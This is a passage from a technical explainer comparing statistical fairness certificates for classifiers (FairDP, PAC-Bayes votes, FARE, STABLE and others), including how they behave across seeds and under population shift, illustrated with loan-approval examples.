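| Weighted vote | Adult, gender | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Weighted vote | Adult, race | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Weighted vote | COMPAS, gender | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Weighted vote | COMPAS, race | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
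| Weighted vote | German Credit, age | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.039 |
| Weighted vote | Medical expenditure, gender | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.045 |
| Random draw | Adult, gender | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Random draw | Medical expenditure, gender | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| FARE | Health, age | 0.79 | not reported | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The accuracy in the FairDP row comes from the run with M = 1 and a budget of 1, while the measured gaps are for budgets from 0.5 to 2. Bastian and colleagues use PAC-Bayes bounds to certify two kinds of classifier, the weighted vote and the random draw. For each dataset, they trained many versions and kept the one with the best average certificate, regardless of accuracy. The numbers for both kinds are averages over five runs.

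On Adult, FairDP and the weighted vote have about the same accuracy and similar certificates. The vote's certificate is better founded because the PAC-Bayes bound remains valid on training data. But the vote seems to be extremely simple. For race, the vote and the random draw have exactly the same error and gap, which would be a strange coincidence unless one stump had all the weight. If so, the certified model is a single threshold rule that is right about 80% of the time. FairDP's neural network, with 41 features, does no better at a budget of 1.

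COMPAS is the most informative of these datasets because the vote is 11 points more accurate than a constant answer and its gap is large enough to matter. The certificate exceeds the measured gap by about 0.1 for both gender and race. An auditor who applied a limit of 0.2 to the certificate would reject the model for either attribute, although both measured gaps are within the limit.

On the medical data, the vote's certificate is 0.40, nine times the measured gap. Bastian and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. With 41 features and ten thresholds for each, there are at least 410 stumps, which makes it harder to find weights that give a tight bound. The random draw has a certificate of 0.069 with nearly the same accuracy, so the looseness comes from turning the random draw into a fixed vote. A bank that needs one fixed model would have to accept a certificate nearly six times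 as large here.

### When the best certificate belongs to a coin flip

On Adult, the random draw with the best certificate for gender is wrong about 43% of the time, while refusing everyone is wrong only 24% of the time. Bastian and colleagues chose the draw with the smallest certificate, which favoured decisions close to random, where approval rates hardly differ between groups.

Their results for the older method of Oneto and colleagues are an extreme case. Its demographic parity results have an error rate between 49% and 50% on all four datasets, so the classifier is in effect guessing at random. Its measured gaps are mostly about 0.001 or less, but its certificates for gender are 0.035 on Adult, 0.057 on the medical data, 0.136 on COMPAS and 0.221 on German Credit. Random guessing produces almost no gap, so these certificates are almost entirely margin and show how much of a certificate's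 size can come from the sample alone. A regulator who required a certified gap below 0.2 on German Credit would reject even this classifier.

Bastian and colleagues write that their newer bound is tighter than the older one, but their table of certificates shows the opposite, probably because the labels of two rows are swapped. Where one stump has all the weight, the vote and the random draw are the same classifier, so the newer formula should give both the same certificate. On Adult, the vote's equalized-odds certificate is 0.0387, which matches the row labelled with the older method, while the row labelled with the newer one has 0.068. The comparison above uses the numbers with the labels switched back.

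The newer bound reduces the demographic parity certificate substantially on some datasets, from 0.28 to 0.10 for German Credit and gender and from 0.12 to 0.07 on the medical data. For COMPAS, both formulas give 0.13 because the random draw approves close to half of everyone, and the newer bound has no advantage at that rate. On German Credit, though, the model with the smaller certificate is barely more accurate than approving everybody, so the tight bound applies to a model that hardly distinguishes between applicants.

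For the other two gaps, the certificates are further from the measured values. On Adult with gender, the vote's measured equality-of-opportunity gap is 0.018, but its certificate is 0.11, again because few women in the data have high incomes. The equalized-odds certificate is 0.039, against a measured 0.008, but it limits the label-weighted average, so on its own it would allow a difference of 0.16 among people with high incomes.

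### FARE against deliberate discrimination

FARE's certificate covers every classifier that anyone might build on its processed data, so the gap of one classifier is a poor measure of how tight the certificate is. On Health, Jovanović and colleagues took a representation with a certificate of 0.39. Their standard network built on it had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 0.26. They then trained 24 more classifiers of various types on the same representation, half to be accurate and half to discriminate as much as possible. All 24 had gaps below 0.39. Some of the accurate ones had larger gaps than the standard network, so testing only one type of classifier would have underestimated how large the gap could be.

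The certificate is much looser when a task requires little distinction between people. Jovanović and colleagues also tested whether one representation can serve new tasks, such as predicting whether a patient's main condition belongs to a particular category. For each task, they looked for the most accurate classifier with a measured gap of at most 0.05. The certificates for these classifiers ranged from 0.12 to 0.57.

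The 0.57 comes from a task coded MIS, where FARE had an accuracy of 78.7% and three competing methods had 78.6% or 78.7%. These nearly identical accuracies suggest that all four classifiers predicted the same outcome for almost everyone, and a constant prediction has no gap on any representation. FARE's representation still contained enough information about age for someone else to discriminate, and the certificate correctly accounted for this.

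On the three tasks with a certificate of 0.12, allowing a measured gap of up to 0.20 instead of 0.05 raised accuracy by 3.7 to 4.9 percentage points, but it also raised the certificates to about 0.5. FARE's best accuracy on the main tasks was within 1.5 points of that of a model trained on the original data, but its certificates were loosest where its accuracy was highest.

Certificates follow measured gaps more closely when there is more data. They were tighter for the whole United States than for California alone. To isolate the effect of sample size, Jovanović and colleagues copied the Californian dataset up to 32 times and recalculated the certificates as if all the copies were new people. The certified limits came much closer to the measured gaps. Copying data adds no information about the real population, so this only shows what would happen with a larger sample of similar people.

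How the cells are formed also matters. Jovanović and colleagues tried replacing their decision tree with *k*-means, a standard method that groups similar people without regard to fairness, using between 2 and 500 cells. The certificates were valid, but both they and the measured gaps were much worse than with the tree.

### Does privacy noise make models fairer?

Tran and colleagues conclude that more noise gives a better fairness certificate, and they describe two earlier studies of private models as consistent with this. Their Adult results above are also consistent with it. But they also cite evidence for the opposite view, from *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) and later work. These studies report that private training can widen accuracy gaps between groups, with the largest losses in underrepresented groups.

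Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. On Adult, a perfect model is equally accurate for men and women but has a demographic parity gap of 0.19. A model that gives everyone a negative prediction has a demographic parity gap of 0, but it is right about 89% of the women and only 70% of the men, an accuracy gap of 0.19. If noise pushes a model from the first towards the second, the demographic parity gap shrinks and the accuracy gap grows, so FairDP's claim and Bagdasaryan's finding can both be true of the same model.

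In this example, the larger group loses more accuracy because more men than women have high incomes. In other data the smaller group may lose more, for instance because the noise hides a pattern that the model has to learn from only a few people. Tran and colleagues mention two theoretical results of this kind. One shows that differential privacy conflicts with equality of opportunity, and the other that private learning has trouble being accurate for minority groups when the data contain many rare types of people.

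The noise may not have caused the fall in the Adult gap from 0.079 to 0.014, because FairDP also differs from ordinary training in other ways, such as the group copies and the weight limit. The experiment with the weight limit, M, suggests that it matters a great deal. With the privacy budget fixed at 1, changing M moved the gap on Adult from 0 to 0.027. Changing the budget from 0.5 to 2 moved the gap less, from 0.014 to 0.025.

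Noise alone is also an unlikely explanation because Mangold and colleagues proved that, with enough training examples, a private model is about as fair as the same model without noise. Their proof may not cover FairDP's networks, but if the result holds there, most of the 0.065 drop came from the other changes. Training FairDP with and without noise, using the same M and the same group copies, could settle this.

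Noise clearly reduced the gap in one case, the dataset that Tran and colleagues built to make the noise large. But it did so by making the decisions more random, and the AUC also fell.

DPSGDF's result on Law School fits this pattern. The method, which tries to undo the accuracy losses that private training causes in some groups, had a larger demographic parity gap than ordinary private training (0.23 against 0.20). Tran and colleagues suggest that noisy training on all the groups together hides information in the smaller groups' data. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate model also reproduces more of the difference in admission rates between the groups. Both effects could contribute.

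A bank that adds privacy should not assume that this will make its model more or less fair. It has to measure the gap it cares about, along with each group's accuracy and approval rate. If the gap has shrunk because the model now rejects nearly everyone, the approval rates will show it.

### How much do gaps vary between runs?

Bastian and colleagues report the standard deviation of each result over five random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. The table gives the average and standard deviation for the weighted vote and demographic parity.

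| Data and groups | Certified gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.053 ± 0.001 | 0.038 ± 0.002 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| German Credit, age | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.039 ± 0.043 |
| Medical expenditure, gender | 0.40 ± 0.12 | 0.045 ± 0.008 |

For German Credit, the measured gap varies across seeds by more than its average. Most of this variation probably comes from the test split rather than from training. The seed seems to determine which 20% of the people are in the test set, and with only 30 young people in it, a few decisions change the gap a lot. The test split can also explain the spread for COMPAS. With test groups of about 420 and 630 people, each with an approval rate near 50%, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 even if the model never changed.

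The variation is different on the medical data, where the measured gap is stable but the certificate has a standard deviation of 0.12. Training the vote once could easily give a certificate of 0.28 or 0.52 for models that behave almost identically. The search for suitable weights seems to find good solutions in some runs and poor ones in others. Trying several seeds and publishing the smallest certificate would use up some of the allowed probability of error with each additional attempt.

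Votes over fixed stumps are a mild test because training them involves little randomness, and neural networks vary more. Ganesh and colleagues found that the order of the training examples alone can change a network's gap considerably from one epoch to the next, while its accuracy stays the same. This variation matters for small differences between settings, such as the 0.011 between FairDP's gaps at budgets of 0.5 and 2. Even without variation between training runs, sampling error gives the gap a standard deviation of about 0.005 on a test set a fifth the size of Adult with approval rates around 6%.

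Tran and colleagues report very small p-values for their main comparisons, such as 0.0000000025 for the difference between FairDP and ordinary private training on Law School. Chance variation between the compared runs is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. But if the runs shared one test set, the p-value doesn't account for the choice of people in that set. This hardly matters for a difference of 0.05 on Law School, which has 86,022 people, but it would matter a lot for a small dataset like German Credit.

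These experiments cannot check the confidence level itself. In every row of the comparison above, the certificate is higher than the measured gap, as it should be. But if a method's certificates were too low 20% of the time instead of the promised 5%, five independent runs would still all succeed with a probability of 33%. FARE's 24 classifiers don't help, because they are all compared with the same certificate, computed once from one sample. To tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one, researchers would need dozens of certificates from separate samples and a population whose true gap they know. Artificial data would make this easy, since researchers set the true approval rates and can draw as many samples as they need.

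## Does a certificate hold when the population changes?

FairDP's worst-case bound holds for any population but is nearly always about 1. The useful certificates above limit the gap in the population that supplied the data, but a bank will use its model on later applicants, who may differ. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), a classifier trained on a US state's 2014 income data can have a larger demographic parity gap and lower accuracy on the same state's 2018 data.

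### Adding the shift to the certificate

The simplest correction uses the total variation distance between a group's old and new populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of people. If 30% of group A's applicants were under 40 last year and 35% are this year, the distance is at least 0.05. When the distance is γ, replacing a share γ of the old population is enough to turn it into the new one.

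Each replaced person adds between 0 and 1 to the group's total, so the group's positive rate can change by at most γ. This is true of a fixed model's decisions and also of the chances of approval in a noise-averaged rate. In the worst case, the highest group's rate rises by γ and the lowest group's rate falls by γ. Therefore

new gap ≤ certificate + 2γ

A certificate of 0.04 thus stays within a limit of 0.10 if no more than 3% of each group changes (γ ≤ 0.03), and within a limit of 0.20 if no more than 8% changes. Without more information, a smaller correction might not hold, because the model could approve every newcomer in A and refuse every newcomer in B.

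The distance has to be measured over the people used to compute the gap. For demographic parity these are all the members of a group, and for equality of opportunity only those with a positive label. A distance measured over the whole population limits the shift in a small group much less, because when the population shifts by γ, a group can shift by up to γ divided by its share of the population. Women with high incomes are 3.6% of the Adult dataset, so a shift of 0.01 in the whole dataset could replace 28% of them.

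### When only the share of positives changes

Much tighter corrections are possible if one knows what kind of change to expect. Suppose that more women earn high incomes than before, but that women with high incomes are otherwise the same kind of people as before, and so are the other women. The model then treats each of the two sets as it always has, and only their proportions change:

positive rate = share of positives × true positive rate + (1 − share of positives) × false positive rate

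The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom it approves. If these rates stay at 0.6 and 0.1 while the share of women with high incomes rises from 0.11 to 0.21, women's positive rate rises from 0.155 to 0.205, an increase of 0.05. The total variation distance is 0.10, so the general correction would have allowed for an increase twice as large.

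When a group's base rate changes but the model's true and false positive rates for that group stay the same, the group's selection rate changes by the change in base rate times the difference between those two rates, which is 0.5 in this example. The difference is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that gives everyone the same answer, so the demographic parity gap of an accurate model is more sensitive to this kind of shift.

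The gap depends on the direction of the shift as much as its size. If 30% of men have high incomes and the model has the same two rates for men as for women, men's positive rate is 0.25. The gap then falls from 0.095 to 0.045 if the share of women with high incomes rises by 0.10, and grows to 0.145 if that share falls by 0.10.

The equality-of-opportunity gap doesn't change in either case, because it compares only people with a positive label, and the model approves the same proportion of them as before. The larger of the two equalized-odds differences doesn't change either. The label-weighted average that Bastian and colleagues use does change, because its weights are the proportions of people with each label. In the loan example, it would rise from 0.19 to 0.25 if the share of applicants who would repay fell from 70% to 50%.

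### FairDP's shift experiment

Tran and colleagues assume that each group's training and test data come from the same distribution, then test what happens when they don't. They change how often each combination of group and label occurs and measure the shift by γ, here the total variation distance between these frequencies in the training and test data. They compare the certificate with the measured gap for several values of γ and several privacy budgets, on all three datasets and for all three gaps. In their graphs, the certificate still holds under some shift, which they take as evidence that it is robust in practice.

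This is a real test only for demographic parity. Changing the frequencies leaves the people within each combination of group and label the same, apart from sampling noise. The equality-of-opportunity gap and the larger equalized-odds difference therefore can't move, whatever γ is. Their certificates would pass at any γ if they pass at 0. (The equalized-odds figures in the paper look like label-weighted averages, which could move.)

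Even for demographic parity, γ is a poor measure of how severely a shift tests a certificate. Cutting men's share of the Adult dataset from 67% to 50% without changing anybody's chance of a high income gives a γ of 0.17, but the gap does not change. A shift with a much smaller γ can change the gap if it alters the share of positives within a group.

If the earlier estimates for the FairDP model with M = 1 are right, its true positive rate is about 0.23 and its false positive rate about 0.02. A change of 0.10 in women's share of high incomes, which corresponds to a γ of only 0.033, would then move their positive rate by about 0.02. The gap of 0.027 would shrink to about 0.006 if the share rose and grow to about 0.048 if it fell. The certificate was about 0.044, so it would hold after the rise but not after the fall. It is valid in the experiment because of its margin for sampling error, and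 no theorem guarantees that this margin is available for population shift.

### The worst fair population within a distance

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit on a model's average loss, such as its error rate, in any "fair" population within a set distance of the training population. A population is fair if each label makes up the same share of every group. The certificate does not limit the gap between groups. Kang, Li and colleagues reason that a model that learned a bias from skewed data will do badly when the skew is gone.

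They measure distance with the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. The method divides people into subpopulations, one for each combination of group and label. If only the sizes of the subpopulations change, which Kang and colleagues call sensitive shifting, then

H² = 1 − sum over subpopulations of √( old share × new share )

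In a fair population, the share of each combination is the group's share k times the label's share r. The certificate is the largest value of

sum over subpopulations of k × r × (model's average loss in the subpopulation)

for which H is at most a chosen limit ρ. The losses are constants that the engineer measures once, so the size of the model doesn't affect the amount of computation. For finite samples, the method replaces these losses with Hoeffding upper limits.

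Applied to the loan example with ρ = 0.2, the calculation gives the following.

| Subpopulation | Share now | Error rate | Share in the worst fair population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| A, would default | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B, would repay | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| B, would default | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The error rate is 21% among the bank's current applicants and 27% in the worst fair population, so the certificate is 0.27. If ρ were below 0.078, there would be no certificate, because no fair population is that close to the current applicants. Kang and colleagues interpret the lack of a certificate as a sign that the training data are highly unfair.

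They describe the optimisation as convex, which would mean a solver can't get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. The set of allowed populations is convex, but the objective multiplies two unknowns, k and r, and can have two peaks, for instance when the model's errors fall mostly on A's repayers and B's defaulters. A solver that stops at the lower peak would return a certificate that is too low. With two groups and two labels there are only two unknowns, and a search over a fine grid avoids the problem.

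In the harder case, general shifting, the people within each subpopulation may change too. The method bounds each subpopulation's loss using the loss's average and variance, and splits the ranges of k and r into small cells, each with its own convex problem. With the step of 0.005 that Kang and colleagues used, two groups and two labels give 40,000 problems. This certificate isn't tight, because the bound on each subpopulation's loss is loose.

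Kang and colleagues tested small networks on six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. For each scenario they generated 30,000 random fair populations and compared the model's loss on them with the certificate. Under sensitive shifting, the certificate was usually close to the worst loss they found. Under general shifting it was looser but still informative. Ruling out populations with very unequal group sizes made the certificate tighter.

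A limit on the average error is only weakly linked to the fairness gaps. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate in every subpopulation is at most ε, then the demographic parity and equalized-odds gaps in a fair population are also at most ε. But a limit of 0.27 on the average error doesn't limit the error in every subpopulation to 0.27, because the model could be wrong about everyone in a subpopulation that makes up 27% of people. In the loan example, the highest subpopulation error rate is 0.50, so the proposition limits the gaps to 0.50 at any distance, while the actual equalized-odds gap is 0.40.

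The certificate also does not cover most of the populations a bank will encounter. Men in the Adult dataset have high incomes far more often than women, and men and women in a population a few years later would probably still differ in this way.

### Telling the algorithm what will change

A developer who expects a particular demographic change can build it into the safety test that a model must pass. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) do this in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* with Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms. The test computes its upper limit for the future population instead of the present one (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). The developer has to supply either the exact demographic proportions at deployment or a range for each one.

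Suppose a certificate covers the gap in approval rates between groups A and B, and the population's age mix changes. Half of each group is now under 40. The model approves 25% of A at any age, but 10% of B's younger members and 30% of the older ones, so the current gap is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. If the developer expects 80% of both groups to be under 40, B's rate will be 0.14 and the gap 0.11. If the developer knows only that the share under 40 will be between 40% and 70% in both groups, the gap will be between 0.03 and 0.09, and the test has to use 0.09.

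One way to compute the future rate is to weight each person by the expected share of their age band divided by its present share. In the first case, younger applicants get a weight of 1.6 and older ones a weight of 0.4. The Hoeffding margin grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it becomes 1.6 times as wide. If a band is 10% of the data and the developer expects it to be 50%, the largest weight is 5, and the test needs 25 times as many people for the same margin.

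If only the groups' shares of the population change, the certificate needs no correction, because a gap compares rates within groups, and those rates don't depend on group size.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, used the original code to reproduce the experiments. They summarise the main claim as fairness guarantees without a loss in performance, given enough training data. Jin and colleagues object that developers often don't know the future proportions. Their certificate, FairSmooth, doesn't require them and holds for any input, but it doesn't limit any of the three gaps. Census projections could supply intervals for the proportions of each age group or sex. They are less helpful for a bank whose new advertising campaign attracts a different kind of customer within each age band.

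### A whole range of group sizes

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, cover every group proportion in a range at once. If group B makes up a share π of the population, the overall positive rate is

A's rate + π × (B's rate − A's rate)

The overall rate is a straight line in π, and the absolute value of its slope is the demographic parity gap. Changing π therefore changes the overall rate but not the gap. With rates of 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as B's share of the population grows from 0 to 1.

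Their method, STABLE, keeps the slope small and the line close to a target rate t. It trains many models on the same data, each with weights that imitate a different group proportion, and then finds the mixture of these models with the lowest error that satisfies the constraint. The theorem limits both quantities, with high probability:

- gap ≤ c / s;
- distance of the overall rate from t ≤ c × (1 + |π − m| / s).

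Here c combines the engineer's chosen tolerance with the sampling errors, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the proportions used in training. If the proportions are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, s is 0.23. With c = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.087, and the overall rate is within 0.055 of the target even when B makes up 90% of the population. These limits apply to the mixture's average output, so they cover actual decisions only if the bank makes each decision at random, with that average as the probability.

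Taturyan and colleagues also explain why a limit over every population within some KL divergence is a bad substitute. For two groups of equal size, the radius must be 0.37 to include all proportions from 10% to 90%. That radius also allows the applicants within each group to change, so in the loan example it includes a population in which the model approves 97% of A and about 18% of B, a gap of 0.79. Changing only the group sizes would have left the gap at 0.06.

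On Adult and COMPAS, STABLE kept the overall rate closer to the target than any competing method, but it lost more accuracy on Adult when the demographic parity gap had to be small. Taturyan and colleagues then trained models on census data from California and tested them in 11 other states. STABLE again stayed closest to the target, though its rate varied slightly across the states. They attribute this variation to differences between states other than racial composition, which is the only change the theory covers.

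### When to measure again

All these corrections need a number from outside the data, such as γ, ρ or a future proportion. Before deployment there may be no alternative. Once new applicants arrive, the bank could use them to estimate γ, but it would be easier to measure the gap on them directly.

Measuring the demographic parity gap again on the new population takes few people. Suppose the certificate is 0.04 and the bank suspects a γ of 0.05, which raises the limit to 0.14. With 738 new applicants per group, the two Hoeffding margins add up to 0.10. If the newly measured gap is 0.025, the new limit is 0.125, which is below 0.14 and doesn't depend on a guess about γ. The bank only has to know each applicant's group and the model's decision, and it can run the model on new applicants before acting on the decisions. The runtime monitors described earlier keep such a limit valid while applicants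 continue to arrive.

Equality of opportunity is harder to remeasure because the bank learns who repays only months or years later, and only for applicants it approved. To estimate how many of the others would repay, it could approve a small random sample of them and accept some losses. Until those results arrive, the old certificate is the best available, and it remains correct if only the shares of groups and labels have changed. A recession that makes previously reliable borrowers default would break that assumption, because it would change the kind of people who have a positive label.
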